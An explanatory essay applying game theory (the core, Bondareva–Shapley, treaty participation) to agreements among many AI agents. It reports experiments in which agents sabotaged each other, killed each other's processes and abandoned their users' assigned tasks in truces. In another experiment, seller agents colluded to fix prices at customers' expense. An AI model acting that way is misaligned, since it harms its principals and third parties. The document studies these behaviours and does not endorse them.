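# How the number of parties affects the stability of agreements among AI agents

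## What makes an agreement among many agents stable

An agreement among several agents is stable when nobody who could break it or leave it would gain by doing so. Economists and philosophers have long suspected that stability gets harder to achieve as the number of parties grows. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), a study of cooperation in large groups, opens with the classic statement of this idea, from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each can easily know the other's mind and sees that the whole project ends if he fails to do his part. He thought a thousand people could not do the same, because they would find it hard to settle on so complicated a plan and harder still to carry it out, and each would look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

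Hume combined several difficulties. Agreeing on a plan is an information problem that better communication might solve, but people would have an incentive to leave the digging to others even if the plan were perfect. Each of the two neighbours is also *pivotal*, meaning that his choice changes the collective outcome, because the meadow stays wet if he stops digging. In a group of a thousand, the others would probably finish the job if one person stopped. Hume's remedy was government, since magistrates have a direct interest in getting such works done.

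Hume went too far in calling the larger scheme "impossible". Sugaya and Wolitzky point to the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. The federation monitors its members' sales, and it can search a rule-breaker's premises, impound the syrup and eventually seize the farm. It has government backing, but they also cite the farmers, fishers and herders whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, many of whom managed common resources without an outside enforcer. In both kinds of case, people can identify and punish whoever broke the rules. Size alone does not make an agreement fail, so what matters is how size affects incentives and information.

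The question now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps for a *principal*, the person or organisation that set the task. Most current agents use a large language model to make decisions and are called language-model agents. Agents with different principals increasingly draw on the same budgets, edit the same code and trade in the same markets. They can interfere with each other even without communicating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, lists "substrate coupling", in which a shared environment is the only link between agents.

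Such agents have already made some small agreements. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without being told about the others. They soon took each other for saboteurs, and locked each other out or killed each other's processes. Even so, 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. But a group of three is almost as small as Hume's two neighbours, so these truces are not evidence that three hundred agents could make one.

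A *party* is an agent that decides for itself whether to join and keep an agreement, so fifty copies that carry out a single decision are one party. Agents that resemble each other are still separate parties if each makes its own decision. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model chose an identical name for their working branch of the code, though no agent had decided for the rest. Similar agents may, however, break an agreement at the same time. Agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, all defected at the same moment.

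### Who enforces the agreement, and who might leave it

A *binding agreement* is one that an outside authority or a technical device enforces once the parties have signed it. A court can do this, as can a platform that holds a deposit from each agent and returns it only if the agent does what it agreed to do. A *self-enforcing agreement* has no such enforcement. Each party keeps it because it benefits more from keeping it than from breaking it. Each judges for itself whether the others have broken the agreement, and the only remedy is to stop cooperating.

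Having many parties can destabilize both binding and self-enforcing agreements. A binding agreement is at risk before it is signed, because nobody has to sign and a party may prefer to stay out or to sign something else with a smaller group. A self-enforcing agreement remains at risk for as long as it runs.

Some of the Mythos 5 truces do not fit either definition well. The agents proposed and ran a performance contest between the languages, and the losers handed the program over to the winner, giving up what their users had asked for. No outsider enforced the result. It is also not clear that keeping the bargain paid, if an agent's payoff is success at its assigned task. Perhaps the losers expected an endless fight to be worse, or perhaps training has given these models some inclination to honour a result they have accepted. If the second explanation is right, a theory based only on payoffs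 will underestimate the agreements such agents can sustain. The economic theory assumes that parties follow their payoffs, so it is safest to apply its results to agents only to the extent that they do.

An agreement can also collapse because several parties leave together, even if none would gain by leaving alone. Suppose the principals of five agents jointly rent a computing cluster that none of them could afford alone. None gains by leaving alone, but three of them might find that splitting a smaller cluster costs each of them less than their present share. The five-way rental could therefore collapse even if it is a *Nash equilibrium*, an arrangement in which no single party gains by changing its own behaviour. A *coalition* is a set of parties that act together under an agreement, and the *grand coalition* is the one that contains everybody. Ten parties can form 1,023 coalitions, counting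 single parties and the whole group, and a hundred can form about 10^30. Requiring that no coalition gains by leaving is thus much more demanding than requiring that no individual does, and it becomes more so with each new party.

### Coordination and cooperation

Agreements can fail even when nobody has a reason to cheat. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, two people agree to meet at the cathedral but set off for different ones. They want the same thing and lack only information. This is a failure of *coordination*, which means settling on the same option when nobody gains by deviating from it. *Cooperation* means keeping to an option even though each party would gain by deviating. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) makes much the same distinction for AI agents, separating miscoordination among agents with shared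 aims from conflict among agents with divergent ones.

The clash of branch names was a coordination problem. A simple naming rule would fix it, and once the rule is in place, no agent has a reason to break it, whether there are thirty agents or thirty thousand. Adding parties makes such a convention harder to reach but no harder to keep. A harder problem for large agreements arises when agents share a job queue of limited capacity, as in an Anthropic experiment where one run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Each agent then gets ahead by asking more often, and would still do so if all the others had promised restraint.

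Many situations contain both. All three translating agents would have been better off with a settlement than with permanent sabotage, but each preferred a settlement that used its own language.

A stable agreement is also not necessarily desirable. When Anthropic gave three to eight selling agents a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The sellers were cooperating at the expense of their customers, who would be better off if the agreement collapsed.

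The standard setting for cooperation problems is the *public good*, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not contribute to it. *Free riding* is enjoying what an agreement produces without doing one's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the incentive to free ride can cause harm even when nobody actually free rides, because if everyone waits for the others to contribute, there is no good for anyone to enjoy.

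### A running example

Suppose N agents with different principals all depend on the same code library. Each agent can spend one unit of its budget on testing the library, which saves each of the N agents, itself included, b = 0.3 units of later trouble.

Suppose that k of the other agents contribute. An agent that also contributes receives 0.3(k + 1) − 1, or 0.3k − 0.7, while an agent that holds back receives 0.3k. Game theorists say that holding back *dominates*, because contributing leaves the agent 0.7 worse off however many others contribute.

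If all N contribute, however, each receives 0.3N − 1, which is 2 in a group of ten and 29 in a group of a hundred, compared with 0 if nobody contributes. (The example needs at least four agents, because with three each would receive −0.1.) Every agent prefers full cooperation to none, but would do better still as the only one not contributing. In a group of ten, a lone defector gets 2.7 instead of 2, while each of the other nine drops from 2 to 1.7, so the defector gains 0.7 and the others lose 2.7 in total. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and it leaves open how many agents would sign an agreement to contribute if the rest could stay out and still benefit.

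Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, had students play this game for real rewards in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student received 50 tokens a round for ten rounds and earned one cent for each token kept. In one set of groups, each token put into the common account earned every member 0.3 cents. If everyone in those groups had contributed all their tokens, each student would have earned more per round than if no one had contributed, by 10 cents in a group of 4 and $14.50 in a group of 100 (50 cents × (0.3N − 1), where N is the group size).

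When the return was 0.3, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10, the opposite of what Hume's conjecture would predict if it applied to group size alone. When the return was 0.75, group size made no visible difference. Most of these students played for course credit instead of cash, but three cash groups of 40 contributed at least as much. The large groups were still far from full cooperation. By the last round, well over a third of the members in groups of 100 were contributing nothing. The students also had no agreement to keep, so the experiment bears only on the temptation that an agreement has to overcome, which did not increase with group size in this game.

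*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) gave language-model agents the same problem. Groups of ten played for ten rounds with a return of 0.3 on each token, so a single round has the same incentives as the example at N = 10. The agents chose what proportion of their current wealth to pay in, so early gains and losses carried over to later rounds.

### Two meanings of "more parties"

Hume's comparison changes both the number of people and the size of each person's share. Two neighbours each own half of the meadow, whereas a thousand owners would each have a thousandth. Either change could be the reason the scheme fails.

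In the example, each contribution gives every agent a fixed benefit of b = 0.3, however many agents there are. This reasonably describes a repaired bug or a published test, which any number of agents can use without reducing its benefit to the others. Alternatively, each contribution could produce a fixed total, r, that the N agents divide equally, so that b = r/N. Capacity on a crowded queue works like this. If an agent's restraint frees room worth 3 units, ten agents gain 0.3 each and a hundred gain 0.03 each. With r = 3, the two versions give the same benefit per agent at N = 10, but dividing the total gives each agent more than 0.3 in smaller groups and less in larger ones.

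| Number of agents | Fixed benefit (b = 0.3): net cost of contributing | Fixed benefit: gain to each if all contribute | Diluted benefit (b = 3/N): net cost of contributing | Diluted benefit: gain to each if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 29 | 0.97 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 299 | 0.997 | 2 |

As the group grows, a fixed benefit to each member increases the gain from cooperating and leaves the temptation to defect unchanged. If the benefit is diluted instead, the gain stays the same and the temptation rises towards the full cost of 1. A single defection costs each of the others 0.3 in the fixed version, whatever the group's size, but only 0.003 in a diluted group of a thousand, a loss they might not notice or might not think worth punishing.

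Much of the disagreement about group size comes from this difference. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, trace the traditional view that larger groups cooperate less to the assumption that extra people always reduce what each gains relative to the cost. They tested both versions on people who made a single decision. In the fixed version, each cent contributed returned half a cent to every player, and people gave more in groups of 40 than in groups of 4. In the diluted version, a player could pay 10 cents to create 30 cents for the others to share, and fewer people did so in groups of 11 than in pairs. Each condition had only 62 to 78 participants. The second result is statistically weaker (p = 0.04, against 0.0002 for the first), but it agrees with earlier work reported by Isaac and colleagues, in which larger groups free rode more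 if each member's return shrank as the group grew. A party that cared only about its own payoff would have given nothing in any of these experiments, so they measure how people respond to the size and spread of the gains, and AI agents may respond differently.

Theoretical models also assume one version or the other, often without much comment. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's opening example, a player's payoff is the fraction of players who cooperate, minus a fixed cost if that player cooperates, so each player's contribution is diluted as the group grows. A result from such a model does not necessarily apply to agents who share a code library.

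According to *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015), the benefit from most real public goods climbs quickly with the first contributions and then levels off. In the paper's experiment, the benefit rose up to a certain number of cooperators and then stopped rising, and cooperation followed a curve as group size increased instead of steadily rising or falling. The benefit from testing a code library probably levels off too, since the first few testers find most of the serious bugs and the hundredth may find none.

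## When some group always does better by leaving

The agents in the library example could do better by withholding their work while still using everyone else's. An agreement is also at risk from groups that leave and do the work themselves. The simplest theory of this risk assumes that a group's earnings after leaving do not depend on what the remaining agents do. For example, agents that left the shared library would copy the code and test it themselves, and neither side would then benefit from the other's tests. The theory mainly concerns binding agreements that nobody has signed yet.

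Suppose three agents can earn 1 by working together, any two can earn p without the third, and an agent alone earns nothing. If p is 0.6, the three can split the 1 equally, because each pair then receives about 0.67 and would lose by leaving. If p is 0.75, as in an example from *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015), any pair would gain by rejecting the equal split. Unequal splits fail too. To keep every pair in, each pair's shares must add up to at least p. Adding these three conditions counts every agent's share twice, so twice the total must be at least 3p. The total is 1, so no split can keep every pair in if p exceeds 2/3.

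If all three agents can earn 1 together and any pair can earn more than 2/3 by leaving, the bargaining has no natural end. Suppose a pair can earn 0.75. If agents A and B leave and take 0.375 each, C has nothing and can offer A 0.45 to switch, keeping 0.30. B can then offer C 0.35 and keep 0.40, which leaves A with nothing and a reason to make the next offer. As long as only two agents work together, the three lose 0.25 in total. Two agents don't have this problem if they earn at least as much together as they do separately, because they can always find a split that leaves neither worse off.

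The general theory describes a situation by its *characteristic function*, which assigns to each coalition S the total v(S) that its members can earn on their own. A coalition *blocks* a proposed division if v(S) is greater than the sum of its members' shares, since the members could then leave and all be better off. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. If the core is empty, some group would gain by leaving no matter how the parties divide the proceeds.

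### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found an exact test for whether the core is empty. In one interpretation of their test, each agent has one working day and can divide it among several coalitions. A coalition S that operates for a fraction λ of the day needs all its members for that time and earns λ times v(S). The fractions are *balanced weights* if they exactly fill every agent's day. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* gives another interpretation, in which λ is the probability that a coalition forms.

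Let V be what the grand coalition earns. In the form given by Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, the theorem is that the core is nonempty if and only if

Σ λ(S) · v(S) ≤ V

for every set of balanced weights. In other words, no schedule of part-time coalitions may earn more than everyone working together full time. With three agents, each of the three pairs can operate for half a day, which fills every agent's day and earns 1.5p. This is more than 1 exactly when p is above 2/3.

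One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose that some division is in the core. Each coalition then receives at least v(S), so Σ λ(S) · v(S) is at most the weighted sum of the coalitions' payments. In that sum, an agent's share appears once for every coalition it belongs to, and the weights of those coalitions add up to 1, so each share counts exactly once and the sum is V. The converse follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. Duality also shows how far an unstable agreement is from being stable, because the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition equals the most that any such schedule could earn.

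### A simple test for identical agents

If the agents are interchangeable, a coalition's earnings depend only on its size s. Any division in the core then stays in the core if two agents swap shares, and so does the average of all the divisions that such swaps can produce. That average is the equal split. It is therefore enough to check the equal split, which no group blocks as long as

v(s)/s ≤ V/N for every s.

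For identical firms, *Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011) requires that no smaller group earn more per firm than the whole group, a test it credits to Rajan (1989). This reduces the number of conditions to check from 2^N − 1 to at most N.

The code library passes the test. With a fixed benefit of 0.3 per contribution, a group of s agents with its own copy earns 0.3s − 1 per head, which rises with s. Nine agents who left a group of ten would get 1.7 each instead of 2, and ninety-nine who left a group of a hundred would get 28.7 instead of 29. *Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups* (Wooders, 1994) gives a similar example in which n players earn n² in total, so each earns more as n grows. The core of that game is nonempty at every size. Such an agreement becomes more secure against departures as it grows, provided that those who leave lose access to what the others produce.

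In the diluted version, everyone earns 2 whatever the size of the group. No group gains or loses by leaving, so the core is not empty, but even a small advantage to working in a smaller group would empty it.

### How size can hurt or help

Whether more parties make the core empty depends on the game, as two examples show. In *majority division*, an odd number N of agents share a budget of 1, and any majority can take all of it. A bare majority has (N + 1)/2 members, so satisfying every bare majority requires 2/(N + 1) per agent, or 2N/(N + 1) in total, which is always more than the budget.

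*Cores of many-player games; nonemptiness and equal treatment* (Wooders, 2009) describes *pair production*, in which any two agents can complete a job worth 1 and a larger group can do no better than split into pairs. With an even number of agents, everyone can receive 0.5 and no group gains by leaving. With an odd number N, one agent is left without a partner and can offer to replace another agent for less than 0.5. The agents would need N/2 in total for no pair to gain by leaving, but they earn only (N − 1)/2.

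| Number of agents | Majority division: needed / available | Shortfall relative to amount available | Pair production: needed / available | Shortfall relative to amount available | Pair-production shortfall per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 / 1 | 50% | 1.5 / 1 | 50% | 0.167 |
| 11 | 1.833 / 1 | 83% | 5.5 / 5 | 10% | 0.045 |
| 101 | 1.980 / 1 | 98% | 50.5 / 50 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 1,001 | 1.998 / 1 | 99.8% | 500.5 / 500 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |

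With three agents, the two games are identical, since any pair can earn 1 and so can all three together. As agents are added, the shortfall in majority division grows towards the whole budget, while in pair production it stays at 0.5, which is trivial when shared among a hundred agents.

The shortfall per agent also falls in majority division, to about 0.01 at N = 101, but only because the shares shrink. The 1994 paper by Wooders avoids this with a game whose total grows with the population. With 99 players, the whole group earns 99, but any 66 of them can also earn 99, which is 1.5 each instead of 1. With 990 or 9,900 players, any two-thirds can still earn as much as the whole group, so the shortfall stays at half a unit per player.

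Stability also does not have to rise or fall steadily as the number of parties grows. In pair production, once there are at least two agents, each additional agent switches the core between empty and nonempty. *Cooperative oligopoly games* studies a market where the core is empty for 3 to 10 firms and nonempty for 11 or more, although this result depends on how departing firms expect the others to react.

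### Approximate cores of large groups

In pair production with 101 agents, an equal split gives each agent 50/101, or about 0.495. Two agents who left could earn 0.5 each, a gain of less than 0.005. If negotiating a new partnership costs more than that, they will stay. Economists say such a division is in the *ε-core*, meaning that no coalition can gain more than a small amount ε (epsilon) per member by leaving.

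Shapley and Shubik (1966), in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, showed that approximate stability of this kind is common in large markets. Economists usually assume that traders have convex preferences, which roughly means that they like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes. Without this assumption the core can be empty, but Shapley and Shubik found that the approximate cores of sufficiently large economies are nonempty (Wooders, 2009).

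Wooders extended the result well beyond markets. The main condition is *small group effectiveness*, which means that a population of any size can split into groups below some fixed size with almost no loss per member. The limit on group size may depend on how small the loss must be, but not on the size of the population. Under this condition, for any positive ε, every sufficiently large population has a nonempty ε-core.

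The proof is easiest to follow when no useful group exceeds a fixed size and the population grows by adding identical batches of agents. Some number of batches gives the highest earnings per batch, and the core is nonempty whenever the total number of batches is a multiple of that number. Any other population has some agents left over, but their number stays below a fixed limit, so in a large population the rest can compensate them by each giving up a tiny amount. In pair production, a hundred matched agents each give up about 0.005 so that the one unmatched agent receives as much as everyone else. *On the nonemptiness of approximate cores of large games* (Allouch and Wooders, 2016) gives a newer proof by a different method.

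The condition is also nearly necessary. Wooders (1992) proves in *Inessentiality of Large Groups and the Approximate Core Property* that the two properties are equivalent when earnings per head are bounded and most players have many substitutes. The game in which 66 of 99 players can earn as much as all 99 fails the condition because a group with a third of the players or fewer earns nothing, however large the population. The game in which n players earn n² also fails it, but its earnings per head are unbounded, so the equivalence does not apply and the core can still be nonempty.

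A stable agreement may still need new terms when more parties join. In another of Wooders's examples, from the 1994 paper, one cook and two helpers can bake a cake worth $10, four cooks can bake one without helpers, and a helper alone can make a cookie worth $1. If there are exactly two helpers for every cook, a cook's pay in the core can be anything from $2.50 to $8. Adding four cooks reduces it to exactly $2.50 and raises each helper's pay to $3.75, because cooks now compete for helpers. An agreement that promised cooks $8 would then break up, even though the larger group still has a stable way to divide the money.

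How useful an approximate core is for AI agents depends on how easily they can regroup. A gain of 0.005 would probably not persuade two companies to renegotiate a contract, but software agents might do so for a fraction of that. But the gain shrinks as the population grows, so in a large population even a small barrier to switching is enough to keep groups from leaving.

### Rising coordination costs

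So far, working on the library in a large group has added no expense. Suppose instead that each member spends 0.02 keeping up with every other member, and that only the first 20 tests find any bugs. A group of more than 20 members then runs 20 tests and shares the expense.

Under these assumptions, ten agents earn 1.82 each. Earnings per member peak at about 4.76 in a group of 32 and then fall. In a group of 100, each member earns 3.82 because each spends almost 2 units on coordination. In any group larger than 32, any 32 members would earn more by leaving together, so the agreement is stable only up to N = 32.

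Splitting the hundred agents into three separate groups of 33, 33 and 34 would raise their total earnings from 382 to 475.3. That is just short of the 475.5 needed to ensure that no group of 32 could do better by leaving, a gap of less than 0.002 per agent. A single agreement among all hundred would thus break up, but a set of smaller agreements would be very nearly stable. Wooders's results predict this kind of outcome when small groups can capture nearly all of the gains.

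Splitting up would be less attractive if the agreement could only achieve its purpose with everyone taking part. Safety standards might be an example, if one agent outside the agreement could harm all the others. But a group's earnings would then depend on outsiders, so the simple theory would no longer apply.

### Paying agents to stay

An outside party can sometimes keep an agreement stable by paying the agents extra on condition that everyone stays. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, define the *cost of stability* as the smallest subsidy that makes the core nonempty. The shortfalls in the table are this subsidy. For the hundred agents with coordination costs, it is 93.5, about a quarter of what they earn together. A platform operator would pay this only if it had its own reasons for wanting a single group, since the agents earn more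 in three groups.

Whether the subsidy grows with the number of parties depends on how much the parties differ. Bachrach and colleagues study *superadditive* games, in which two separate groups never lose by merging. If the agents are also identical, the subsidy never has to exceed V, the grand coalition's own earnings, however many agents there are. A subsidy of V is enough to pay every agent twice its equal share, 2V/N, and at that rate no group earns more by leaving. A group with more than half of the agents receives more than V, which is at least as much as it could earn alone. A group with between a third and a half of the agents receives at least 2V/3. It could earn at most V/2 alone, because there are enough agents to form two separate groups of that size, and together they cannot earn more than V. The same reasoning works for smaller groups. Majority division is the worst case, since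 its subsidy approaches V as N grows.

The required majority matters more than the number of voters. When any q of N equal voters can take the whole budget, the subsidy is N/q − 1 times the budget. A two-thirds rule therefore requires a subsidy of half the budget whether there are 30 voters or 30,000, and a unanimity rule requires none.

When the agents differ, the subsidy needed can reach roughly √N − 1 times the group's earnings, even in a superadditive game. Bachrach and colleagues show this with a geometric arrangement called a finite projective plane. With 993 agents, it yields 993 teams of 32, and any two teams have exactly one member in common. Suppose a team earns 1 if all its members take part. No two teams can work at the same time because they share a member, so the whole population also earns only 1. Each team will leave unless its members receive a total of 1, and each agent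 belongs to 32 teams, so keeping every team takes 993/32, or about 31. The subsidy therefore has to be about 30 times what the agents earn.

Real agents are unlikely to overlap so neatly, but the example suggests that variety among agents may threaten stability more than numbers alone. A thousand agents with the same abilities and resources may be much easier to hold together than a thousand specialists who are each essential to many different teams.

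### Finding out whether an agreement is stable

Even if a stable division exists, the parties may struggle to find or recognise it. Twenty agents can form 1,048,575 coalitions, and checking a division directly requires knowing what each coalition could earn. The full list of Bondareva–Shapley conditions is even longer. According to *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024), researchers have generated all the balanced collections that matter for games of up to seven players, but their method is too inefficient for larger games.

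Garcia-Segador and colleagues avoid listing them all with an algorithm that takes a game with an empty core and changes the coalitions' values as little as possible to make the core nonempty. It handles up to 20 players in a few seconds. In their simulations, the adjusted game more often had only one stable division as the number of players grew, which would leave the parties nothing to bargain over.

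In *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, Conitzer and Sandholm shorten the description of the game by listing only coalitions whose members gain by working together. Delivery companies in different cities, for example, might gain nothing from a merger, so the description can leave out their joint earnings. Deciding whether the core is nonempty is still NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But once the value of the grand coalition is known, a linear program can settle the question quickly. The hard part is finding the best plan for the whole group, which the agents would need to do even if nobody threatened to leave.

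In other settings, even testing whether a proposed division is stable is hard. Bachrach and colleagues prove this for voting games in which agents have different weights, although the problem becomes easy if the weights are small whole numbers. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that also care about their friends' welfare. Both problems are *coNP-complete*, so it is easy to confirm that a particular coalition would gain by leaving, but no known method can quickly rule out every such coalition in all large cases.

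These results concern the hardest cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. They also do not necessarily make agreements less stable, because a blocking coalition is a threat only if its members find each other. An agreement outside the core might last because nobody has noticed a better option. If so, agents better at searching could break up agreements that less capable agents would have kept.

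### Agents that care about whom they work with

Agents may also choose a group for its members, for instance because some agents are more reliable partners than others. In a *hedonic game*, each agent cares only about who else is in its own group. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Kraiczy, 2024) studies what happens in such games as the number of agents grows. In its model, each agent assigns every other agent an independent random value, and its satisfaction with a group is the sum of the values it assigns to the other members.

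If the values are positive on average, a larger group is more likely to stay together. Suppose the values are spread evenly between −0.9 and 1.1, with an average of 0.1. In a group of ten, about three agents on average will have a negative total and prefer to work alone. In a group of a thousand, the average value of an agent's partners is almost always close to 0.1, and the chance that even one agent has a negative total is less than 1 in 10,000. Bullinger and Kraiczy prove that the probability that no agent wants to leave the grand coalition approaches 1 as N grows. If the average is negative, larger groups are less likely to stay together, and the grand coalition typically fails.

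The main results concern values spread evenly between −1 and 1, so agents are as likely to dislike each other as to like each other. A division into groups is *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather move to another group or work alone. As N grows, the probability that a Nash-stable division exists falls to zero. With k groups, each agent has a chance of roughly 1 in k of already being in the one it likes best, so the probability that a given division is stable is at most (1/k)^N. The number of possible divisions also grows with N, but not fast enough to make up for this, especially since some agents dislike every group and would rather be alone.

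Groups can still be stable if other agents can refuse a move. Bullinger and Kraiczy give an efficient algorithm that, with a probability approaching 1, finds groups in which every agent is better off than it would be alone. For any agent, at least one member of every other group would object to its arrival, and at least one member of its own group would object to its departure. The groups grow only with the logarithm of the population size. By the paper's formula, they would have about 40 members in a population of a thousand and about 60 in a population of a million, although the guarantee holds only for sufficiently large populations.

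The result holds because larger groups make objections more likely. If each of 39 colleagues has an even chance of wanting an agent to stay, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 550 billion. A rule that lets any single colleague block a departure would therefore keep almost every agent in place, including those that would be much better off elsewhere. This calculation assumes that preferences are independent, which is unlikely in practice, since most agents would probably want the same reliable partners.

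Bullinger and Kraiczy consider only agents that move one at a time. An outcome in the core must also withstand groups that leave together. Deciding whether a hedonic game of this kind has a nonempty core belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete problems.

Groups can keep forming even where no arrangement is permanent. *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams* (Axtell, 2002) simulated agents that joined and left teams when it served their interests. Free riding could make the teams unstable, depending on their size and how they divided their earnings. Some teams lasted a long time and others soon broke up. In large enough populations, the overall pattern of teams stayed steady even though individual agents kept moving between them.

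## Why only a few parties join when outsiders benefit anyway

If the code library is public, an agent can leave the agreement and still benefit from the tests that others run. It may then gain by staying out even when no group could do better on its own. The simple theory of the core leaves out this incentive.

### The participation game

Economists usually model the decision to join as a two-stage game. Each party first decides independently whether to join. The members then choose the actions that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Members are assumed to carry out their joint decision, so the only way to free ride is to stay out.

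A coalition is *internally stable* if no single member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no single outsider would gain by joining. Each party assumes that nobody else will join or leave in response, so these definitions do not cover farsighted parties that expect one departure to set off others.

The library example is easiest to solve backwards, starting with a coalition that already has k members. A test costs 1 unit and saves the members 0.3k units in total, so it is worth running only if 0.3k is at least 1. Three members would therefore run no tests, while four or more would run one each. Outsiders never test, because each would spend 1 unit to save itself 0.3.

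In a coalition of four, each member gets 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. If one left, the other three would stop testing and the leaver would get nothing, so all four stay. An outsider gets 1.2 and would get only 0.5 as a fifth member, so nobody else joins. In a coalition of five or more, a member would gain 1 and lose 0.3 by leaving, because the others would keep testing.

The stable coalition thus has the smallest k for which kb is at least 1, and the size of the population does not affect it. (A coalition of two or fewer also passes the test, because it runs no tests and one more signature would not change that. Four members is therefore the best stable outcome, but the agents might not reach it.)

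Each test adds 0.3N − 1 to the total payoff, no matter who runs it. Four tests therefore yield 4/N of the possible gain, which is 80% with five agents and 0.4% with a thousand.

In the diluted version, where b = 3/N, the number of agents that must join before testing is worthwhile grows with the group, and the stable coalition is about a third of the population.

| Number of agents | Fixed benefit (b = 0.3): members | Gain per member | Share of possible gain | Diluted benefit (b = 3/N): members | Gain per member | Share of possible gain |
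|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 80% | 2 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 40% | 4 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.2 | 4% | 34 | 0.02 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 334 | 0.002 | 33.4% |

The coalition achieves a third of the possible gain, much more than 0.4%, but almost none of it goes to its members. With a thousand agents, the 334 members together receive less than 1 of the 668 units gained, while each outsider gets 1.002. The coalition stops growing as soon as its members break even, so a signing cost of just 0.003 per member would prevent it from forming. Recruiting more members would not help, since nobody would then be pivotal and each would prefer to leave.

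### From cartels to treaties

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces the two stability conditions to d'Aspremont and colleagues' 1983 study of price-fixing. Members of a cartel hold back output to keep the price high, and a firm outside the cartel can sell as much as it likes at that price. Pollution treaties have the same problem, since every country enjoys cleaner air whether or not it signed, and no authority can force it to sign. Carraro and Siniscalco applied the conditions to treaties in 1993, and Barrett did so in 1994 in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. According to Grabisch and colleagues, both studies found that typically only two or three countries would join without extra incentives.

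The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a worked example of Barrett's one-shot model. Each of N identical countries receives a benefit w from every unit of pollution that anyone removes. Removing q units costs a country cq²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone removes w/c units, at which point the next unit would cost it more than w. A member of a coalition of k countries also counts the benefit to its partners, so it removes k times as much. Countries therefore remove a little pollution even without a treaty, and each new member leads the other members to remove more.

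With ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, the payoffs are:

| Members | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Once two countries have signed, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and by assumption it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member but 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out. A stable agreement therefore has three members whenever there are at least three countries.

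With ten countries, an agreement among three of them achieves about 12% of the possible improvement. The same formulas give 0.12% with a hundred countries and 0.0012% with a thousand. The share falls faster than in the library example because full cooperation would require each country to clean up more as the number of beneficiaries grows, whereas an agent in the library never runs more than one test.

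Members stay in the treaty because the others would clean up less if one left. This threat is credible because cutting back would then be in the others' own interest. But FAO notes that when there are many parties, one defection does the remaining members little harm, so they have no reason to respond harshly.

The exact number of members depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Of the four versions that FAO lists, one supports three members, one supports two, and one supports none. The fourth can support any number from none to all N countries, depending on the parameters. In that version the benefit levels off as countries clean up more, so outsiders have less reason to act when members do more. It can produce a large coalition in a large population, but only when full cooperation would be barely better than no agreement.

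### Large coalitions that achieve little

Barrett also considered a version in which members choose their emissions first, knowing how outsiders will react. According to *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* (Rubio and Ulph, 2006), his simulations produced stable coalitions of every size from two countries to all of them. However, the simulations allowed countries to emit negative amounts of pollution.

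Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the leadership model with algebra instead of simulation. They found that with more than four countries, exactly one coalition size is stable, and it is always two, three or four. Members' welfare is also almost at its lowest at that size. This seemed to contradict Barrett's finding that larger coalitions could be stable.

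Rubio and Ulph disagreed with such papers' practice of considering only parameters that never lead to negative emissions. They instead let countries cut their emissions to zero but no further, and found that Barrett's key results held. The four-member limit that Grabisch and colleagues report for quadratic benefits and costs therefore depends on excluding cases in which some country would stop emitting altogether.

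Even so, a large coalition may not accomplish much. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022), in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*, report that earlier studies found small stable coalitions when all countries act at the same time, and larger ones that barely improve welfare when members act first. Economists call this the *paradox of cooperation*.

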